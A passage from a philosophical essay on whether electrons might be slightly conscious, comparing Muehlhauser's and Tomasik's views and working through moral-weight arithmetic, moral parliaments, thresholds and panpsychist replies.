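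But even this may not be a disagreement about facts. Neither man believes in objective moral facts, so one could care slightly about electrons and the other not at all without either being mistaken. They might still disagree about what they would value if they thought longer and knew more, and one could be wrong about that.

A verbal dispute can also be worth having. Chalmers points out that it matters what we count as "torture", because the word affects how we treat the people who do it. Similarly, people who accept that electrons are conscious may feel that they ought to care about them, even if they have only agreed to use the word more broadly. We can therefore ask which meaning of "conscious" would be more useful. SelfAwarePatterns suggests a scale that runs from interacting with the environment, through reflexes and models of the body and its surroundings, to models of those models.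 If "conscious" covers everything on the scale, it applies almost everywhere, but we then need another word for what humans and animals have.

### Whether there is something to discover

The test gives a different result for people who aren't type-A physicalists. Chalmers imagines two people who disagree about whether mice are conscious but may agree about everything else concerning mice. Once we ban "conscious", "experience" and "something it is like", they may have no way to state their disagreement. He thinks it would be hasty to conclude that they disagree only about words, because they may have reached what he calls bedrock, a concept so basic that we can't explain it in simpler terms. He contrasts them with two people who agree on everything about a vehicle except whether to call it a car, and whose dispute is only about words.

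Type-A physicalists have to treat "conscious" more like "car". On their view, once we know what a mouse's brain does, there is no further fact about whether the mouse is conscious. If they are wrong, there may be a fact about whether an electron has experiences that doesn't depend on how we define "conscious". In 2016 Muehlhauser wasn't certain that type-A physicalism was true, so he had some reason to think the question might have a hidden answer. Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument against people who deny that any concept is bedrock.

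Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on who is having it. A Russellian panpsychist who says that electrons are conscious disagrees about what exists with Muehlhauser, who says they aren't. But the panpsychist and Tomasik may agree only in words when they both say that electrons are conscious, because Tomasik denies that electrons have the inner nature the panpsychist has in mind.

Some philosophers think disputes of this kind have no hidden answer. David Papineau's *Illusionism and a posteriori physicalism* concerns two groups who believe that everything is physical. One group says there are no conscious states, because consciousness would need features that nothing physical could have. The other says that conscious states exist and are physical. Papineau concludes that they differ only over how to make an indeterminate word precise, and that they should stop looking for arguments to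 settle the matter. Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, similarly argues that our definitions of consciousness are too imprecise for any fact to settle which entities are conscious, a view known as semanticism.

If Anthis is right, Muehlhauser's "none" and Tomasik's "a little" are both proposals about how to use the word "conscious". But an imprecise word, such as "bald", can still clearly fail to apply to some things, so Anthis needs "conscious" to be imprecise about electrons as well as snails. The definition by example supports him somewhat, since it leaves open whether the negative examples have none of the feature or only a little.

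Physicalists can also argue that the question has a real answer. Chalmers quotes the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, who insists that a whale is a fish while admitting that it has lungs and warm blood. The narrator and a biologist could agree about all the facts and still use "fish" differently. But the biologist's classification is more useful. If we know that an animal is a mammal, we can expect it to feed its young on milk, but we can infer much less from knowing that it swims in the sea.

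Scientists might likewise discover a single process that occurs in all the clear examples of consciousness and in none of the unconscious processing in the same brains. We would then have a good reason to use "conscious" for that process, and could investigate which other systems have it. Tomasik could keep his broader meaning, as the narrator keeps his, but we would learn nothing new about electrons by calling them conscious in that sense.

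Muehlhauser doubts that the discovery will be so simple, because he expects consciousness to involve many processes, as life does. Such a discovery also would not necessarily prove him right about electrons. If the process turned out to be the integration of information, and Barrett's way of extending phi to fundamental physics were correct, an isolated electron would be slightly conscious. Tomasik's conclusion about the electron would then be true, but for a reason unrelated to distance in thingspace.

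## Moral weight when very many systems each count for very little

Muehlhauser and Tomasik's dispute about electrons would hardly matter if it concerned only one, and Tomasik agrees that a single electron would never affect a practical decision. But a tiny weight for each electron, unlike a weight of zero, can add up to more than any given total if there are enough electrons.

### The table maximiser

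In Open Philanthropy's notes, Tomasik uses the example of an agent that wants as many tables as possible to illustrate why slight fit might matter. The agent has to decide to what degree an electron counts as a table. Suppose it must choose between one ordinary table and a universe with so many electrons that writing the number requires special notation. If each electron is a table to even a minute degree, the electrons together might be worth more than the table.

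He gives the same reply to Muehlhauser's sea slugs. An agent that wanted to maximise contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine might favour sea slugs if there were enough of them. It would also give a sea slug more weight than an electron, because the electron is further from the concept, though this depends on how the agent divides up its concepts.

A maximiser needs a score for everything it might produce, but that score can be zero. Tomasik's example shows only what would follow if electrons were slightly tables.

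Even a maximiser that gave electrons moral weight would usually go on making tables. Nailing planks together doesn't change how many electrons there are, so their contribution to the total stays the same.

### Adding up the electrons

The universe contains an estimated 10⁸⁰ electrons. If each electron's moral weight equalled its illustrative fit of 0.01%, or 0.0001, their combined moral weight would be 10⁸⁰ × 0.0001 = 10⁷⁶. Humanity, with about eight billion people at a weight of 1 each, would have a combined weight of 8 × 10⁹. The electrons would have less combined weight than humanity only if each weighed less than 8 × 10⁹ ÷ 10⁸⁰ = 8 × 10⁻⁷¹.

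Tomasik does a similar calculation for hydrogen atoms in *Is there suffering in fundamental physics*, an essay on his website, and gets a break-even figure of about 10⁻⁷⁰. He also estimates the numbers of insects and bacteria on Earth, from which we can calculate break-even figures for them too.

| | Number | Weight at which the total equals humanity's |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 × 10⁹ | 1 |
| Insects | 10¹⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
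| Bacteria | 10³⁰ | 8 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Electrons in the universe | 10⁸⁰ | 8 × 10⁻⁷¹ |

Tomasik gives no numerical weight for an electron, but 0.0001 would be a very strange one if a person has a weight of 1. A human body contains about 2 × 10²⁸ electrons, so one person's electrons would together matter more than all of humanity. For a person to matter more than her own electrons, each electron's moral weight would have to be less than about 5 × 10⁻²⁹. Even at a weight far below that, the universe's electrons would still matter more in total than humanity.

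Even a weight below 10⁻⁷⁰ might not be small enough to ignore over a long enough period. Tomasik generously supposes that intelligent life could last 10²⁰⁰ years. Empty space would still contain brief fluctuations of energy long afterwards, perhaps for 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10⁵⁶ years before one of them started a new big bang. Unless their weight was practically zero, these fluctuations would outweigh everything intelligent beings ever experienced. He warns that this depends on current cosmology, and mentions a 2014 proposal by Sean Carroll and colleagues that such fluctuations don't happen in space that has settled into an unchanging state.

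These sums also assume that we can add the weights of separate systems. Tomasik thinks adding them is ultimately a mistake, because the universe is a single whole, but he has no better method. We could instead refuse to add suffering across individuals and give priority to whoever suffers most. The number of electrons would then not matter. But we would also have to relieve one person's migraine before a million slightly milder ones, which is hard to accept.

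### Whether anyone could help an electron

A large total gives us no reason to act unless we can change it for the better. Tomasik can imagine a very advanced civilisation altering physics on a large scale, for instance by turning the sun's matter into heavier elements if processes in the sun were more painful than those in asteroids. But he says deciding which physical processes involve more suffering seems almost absurd at present. If the amount of sentience depends on energy, which is conserved, perhaps nobody can change that amount.

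It isn't even clear what would be good for an electron. Tomasik thinks two electrons repelling each other are a little like an animal avoiding a harmful stimulus. But he isn't sure that repulsion differs morally from attraction, and he suggests that any force on a particle might be a sign of dissatisfaction. In an online discussion, *Electrons don't think or suffer*, one reader argued that a single electron can't suffer because its states don't vary, though a small group of electrons might have a low moral weight. Tomasik replied that electrons do have physical properties that vary. This answers the reader's point, but we can't tell from it which states would be better for an electron, just as we can't tell from a stone's changing temperature whether the stone is better off warm or cold.

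Tomasik adds that if physics contains a great deal of suffering, it presumably contains a great deal of happiness too. People who want to reduce suffering might then want less physical activity, while those who want to increase happiness might want more. Neither group can work out what to do from the total of 10⁷⁶.

### From slight fit to slight concern

Even if Tomasik is right that an electron slightly fits the concept of consciousness, we would still need a reason to give it slight concern rather than none.

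Giving an electron a very small amount of moral weight is reasonable if it has a small amount of what we care about, such as a very faint pain. If it only resembles a being in pain, we might owe it nothing, in the same way that a drawing of a pound coin isn't worth a penny just because it looks a little like the coin. The argument from thingspace establishes only a resemblance, and even then we need a rule for converting distance in thingspace into degree of fit.

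Tomasik could reply that for a type-A physicalist, pain is just a pattern of activity, so a slight version of the pattern is a slight pain. But this again assumes that what electrons do is a slight version of pain, rather than something else that shares a few features with it.

He also says that his concern comes from feeling as well as argument. When he thinks of himself as a collection of molecules that takes in influences and responds to them, he feels a little empathy for a water droplet, which is another such collection. This gives him a reason to care that someone without the feeling doesn't have. But no feeling is precise enough to settle whether an electron's weight is 10⁻⁶⁹ or 10⁻⁷², and that difference determines whether electrons together matter more or less than humanity.

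The notes suggest one way to get a little evidence about whose intuitions are better. Muehlhauser and Tomasik could both learn many more facts, or follow some other procedure they had agreed on, and see which way their intuitions moved. Muehlhauser might start to feel something for droplets, or Tomasik might stop feeling it.

### Steep weights and cut-offs

Tomasik's moral intuitions roughly match a "moral care function" that gives more weight to certain kinds of complex system. How much electrons matter in total depends on how steeply this weight falls as systems become simpler.

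To see how steeply moral weight would have to fall as systems get simpler, we can use the number of electrons in a system as a measure of its complexity and give a human a weight of 1. This is a poor measure, because a boulder has more electrons than a person, but it makes the arithmetic easy.

| If weight is proportional to | One electron weighs | All electrons weigh |
|---|---|---|
| the number of electrons | 5 × 10⁻²⁹ | 5 × 10⁵¹ |
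| the square of that number | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵⁷ | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| the cube of that number | 1.25 × 10⁻⁸⁵ | 0.0000125 |

Under the first two rules, the universe's electrons together matter far more than all 8 × 10⁹ humans, but under the third they matter much less than one person. A steep enough function would therefore bring Tomasik's practical conclusions close to Muehlhauser's without making any weight zero. But any such function works only up to a certain number of systems, and the fluctuations in empty space might be numerous enough to outweigh us even under the third rule.

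A cut-off would avoid this problem. If Tomasik's function set any weight below some very small amount to zero, electrons would count for nothing, however many there were.

But truncation can't just mean rounding a tiny weight down to zero. If a bank rounds each customer's interest down to the nearest penny, each customer loses less than a penny, but a bank with ten million customers keeps a considerable sum. Similarly, if each electron has a tiny weight, we can ignore one electron but not 10⁸⁰ of them. To ignore them all, we have to say that an electron's weight is exactly zero, as Muehlhauser seems to. If he means only that it is negligible, he has to add up the weights, as Tomasik does.

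### Dividing resources between theories

Tomasik dislikes the idea that suffering in physics could dominate all his moral decisions, and to some extent he would like to limit his concern to animals such as complex vertebrates. He therefore uses something like the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary method". We imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how much we believe it, and the delegates bargain over what to do.

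In his essay on physics, he suggests a possible division of his resources:

- 10% for suffering that is clearly important, such as that of higher animals,
- 25% for insects and other creatures that are less certain to be sentient but very numerous,
- 40% for digital minds that may exist in the far future,
- 25% for the most speculative possibilities, including suffering in physics.

When a policy would help one of these causes and harm another, he imagines a compromise in which each side keeps what matters most to it and gives way on the rest.

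Suppose we give a 1% probability to a theory on which electrons have a total moral weight of 10⁷⁶, and 99% to a theory on which they have none. If we multiply and add, their expected weight is 10⁷⁴, still vastly more than humanity's. In a moral parliament, by contrast, the first theory gets about 1% of the influence, however many electrons there are.

The parliament method keeps electrons from dominating moral decisions, but it doesn't explain why they shouldn't. For someone certain of the theory that gives electrons 10⁷⁶, that theory would hold every seat in the parliament, and every decision would favor electrons. Tomasik avoids this result because he is uncertain which theory is right.

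### Small probabilities

Muehlhauser faces this problem too unless he is certain that electrons lack the required features, which would make their total weight zero. If he allows a small probability that he is wrong, he has to multiply it by the number of electrons, about 10⁸⁰. Suppose he thought there was a one in a billion chance that electrons have the features, and that an electron with them would have a billionth of a billionth of a human's moral weight. Each electron's expected weight would be 10⁻²⁷ of a human's, and all electrons together would have an expected weight of 10⁵³ humans. To keep the total below humanity's, he would need to be extraordinarily confident that electrons don't qualify, or give them far less weight if they do.

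Tomasik argues that even people who think consciousness is either wholly present or wholly absent should allow some probability that the simplest physical events are conscious. Over a long enough time, he argues, even an absurdly small probability would be enough for those events to dominate in total moral weight.

One reply is that we shouldn't act on such small probabilities. Roelofs and Buchanan (2018), in *Panpsychism, intuitions, and the great chain of being*, imagine a table that is in agony until someone paints it red. If the table suffers, leaving it unpainted is far worse than wasting some paint. But unless we are willing to do any number of bizarre things just in case, we have to accept that some probabilities are too low to act on.

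This reply is more useful to Muehlhauser than to Tomasik. If electrons have only a tiny chance of mattering, then either they all have the required features or none does. Almost certainly none does, so we can ignore them and almost certainly overlook nothing that matters. But if each electron definitely has a tiny weight, ignoring them all means overlooking an enormous total. People who simply maximise expected value have to treat the two cases alike, but the rest of us can treat them differently.

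The reply doesn't help with insects, though. Muehlhauser gives a 25% probability that fruit flies are conscious in a way he would care about, which is much too high to ignore. If we apply that probability to all 10¹⁹ insects and suppose that a conscious insect matters a millionth as much as a human, their expected weight equals that of 2.5 × 10¹² humans, about 300 times humanity's. The necessary-feature account may therefore keep electrons, but not insects, from dominating our decisions.

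### One entry for each standard

In a series of posts called *Welfare and moral weights*, St. Jules proposes a model that allows for both vagueness and degrees. Instead of a single number, he gives each animal a list of numbers, with one entry for each precise standard of consciousness or welfare we might adopt. One standard might require an attention schema of a certain sophistication, and another a workspace that broadcasts to a certain number of processes. Each standard also includes an exact method for measuring how well or badly a being's life is going. If a being doesn't meet a standard, its entry is zero. Humans probably meet more standards than other animals, so they have fewer zeros.

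To get an overall moral weight, we could multiply each entry by the importance we give its standard and add up the results. Muehlhauser and Tomasik would then disagree about which standards belong on the list. An electron has some weight if it meets even one listed standard to which we give any importance, and zero weight if every standard that matters requires something electrons lack.

St. Jules uses chickens to show how little this settles. Suppose there are two standards, with an 80% chance that the first is right and a 20% chance that the second is. Humans meet both, but chickens meet only the first, and by that standard a chicken's welfare can vary as much as a human's. To compare a chicken with a human, we also have to decide how much welfare matters by the second standard compared with the first, so we can't simply conclude that a chicken matters 80% as much. The figures below are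 chosen to show the range of answers.

| Importance of the second standard (first = 1) | Chicken | Human | Chicken as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 200,000 = 200,000.8 | 0.0004% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 | 80% |
| 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.00002 = 0.80002 | 99.9975% |

The probabilities are the same in each row, but the chicken's weight ranges from almost nothing to almost the same as a human's. Even a 1% chance that chickens meet the second standard after all would raise the figure in the first row from 0.0004% to about 1%.

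St. Jules doubts that we can justify any particular set of relative weights. Our choice of unit affects the answer. Suppose we think it equally likely that a chicken matters as much as a human and that it matters a hundredth as much. If we fix the human's weight at 1, the chicken's average weight is 0.505. If we fix the chicken's weight at 1, the human's average is 50.5, which makes the chicken worth about 0.02 of a human. St. Jules argues for fixing the human's weight, because our concepts of welfare start from human experience. But he adds that there are several vague human standards to choose from, so the answer still depends on which one we fix. He prefers methods such as moral parliaments, which don't need a common unit.

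St. Jules also asks whether other beings might meet important standards that humans don't. Adding neurons to your brain wouldn't make it any truer that you can suffer, since we use humans to define suffering. But aliens might have a different concept, "a-suffering", and find it unclear whether humans a-suffer at all. He gives at least a 1% probability that important standards of this kind exist. His doubt about insects is that they may lack some necessary function, or have it only under a loose interpretation, not that they simply need more neurons doing what their neurons already do.

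### Arbitrary thresholds

Any standard that some systems fail needs a threshold, and Tomasik objects that thresholds are arbitrary. In *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, Floris and Timmer agree that thresholds are arbitrary but still defend them.

Floris and Timmer distinguish vague thresholds, which have borderline cases, from arbitrary ones, which we have no good reason to put in one place rather than slightly higher or lower. Many philosophers say the threshold for moral status is only vague, and that this is harmless. Floris and Timmer reply that a vague range has its own edges, which are just as hard to justify. They also think vagueness is acceptable when we tell children to come in at dark, but not when the question is whether a being matters at all.

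We could avoid setting a threshold for moral status by saying that any degree of the relevant property is enough. Floris and Timmer object that we would then need to say where the property begins, which is no easier. This isn't a problem for Tomasik, because on his view everything has the property to some degree. But their other objection still applies to him. If more of the property means more moral status, some humans matter more than others, but if any amount gives equal status, beings with only a trace of the property are our equals, and for Tomasik these would include electrons.

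A footnote in the paper raises a possibility close to Muehlhauser's view, that only certain arrangements of features "click" and produce the property that matters. Floris and Timmer think this might work for something as basic as consciousness, though less well for something like autonomy. But its defenders would have to explain why only those arrangements click, and Muehlhauser doesn't yet have an explanation.

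Floris and Timmer propose a moderate discontinuity view, which keeps the threshold but allows only a moderate difference in moral status between beings just above it and beings just below it. Any large difference must come mainly from how far apart two beings are on the scale. Suppose the threshold is 5 on a scale of some property. On the view they reject, a being at 6 might have a moral status of 10 while a being at 4 has a status of 4. Their proposal is hard to reconcile with the belief that all humans matter equally and far more than any animal. If a young child is just above the threshold and a dolphin just below it, the child can't matter far more than the dolphin. An adult could, but only if adults also matter more than young children. Floris and Timmer conclude that we should keep human equality and give up the idea that humans matter far more than any animal.

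Someone who holds the necessary-feature account can accept the proposal. Her concern could be zero for systems well below the threshold, such as electrons, and rise gradually for systems near it and above. But she couldn't give full concern to the simplest conscious animal and none to a slightly simpler animal.

### Which conscious states matter

Even if electrons are conscious, they might not matter morally. Roelofs and Buchanan consider a vegan who becomes a panpsychist. If everything is conscious, and we shouldn't harm conscious beings, it seems she can't eat plants or drink water either. They answer that moral status depends on particular conscious states, such as pleasure, pain and desire, and not on consciousness alone. We know these states from our own lives, so with enough effort we should be able to recognise them in other beings. If a carrot shows no sign of them, that is evidence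 that it isn't suffering, even if it has some alien kind of experience. Some alien states might matter just as much as pain, but Roelofs and Buchanan point out that we also can't rule out that salt crystals matter morally, and that we can't sensibly act on either possibility.

It might also be wrong to destroy a conscious being whatever its experiences are like. Roelofs and Buchanan describe three replies without choosing between them.

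- Destroying consciousness is harmless if it involves no goals and nothing pleasant or unpleasant.
- Destroying consciousness is bad but never happens, because ashes and rubble are conscious too. Death is then bad only because of the pleasure it prevents, the desires it frustrates and the grief it causes.
- Everything has some moral status, but an animal's need to eat outweighs the plant's claim not to be eaten.

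Russellian panpsychists can use the first reply, since they can say that an electron has experience without pain. Tomasik can't easily use it, because he applies his argument about concepts to "suffering" as well as "consciousness".

Tomasik's view is closest to the third reply, on which plants and rocks have some moral weight but animals usually have more. The reply works for comparing one rabbit with one lettuce, but it works for 10⁸⁰ electrons only if each has so little moral weight that the total stays small. Roelofs and Buchanan give no figure for that weight.
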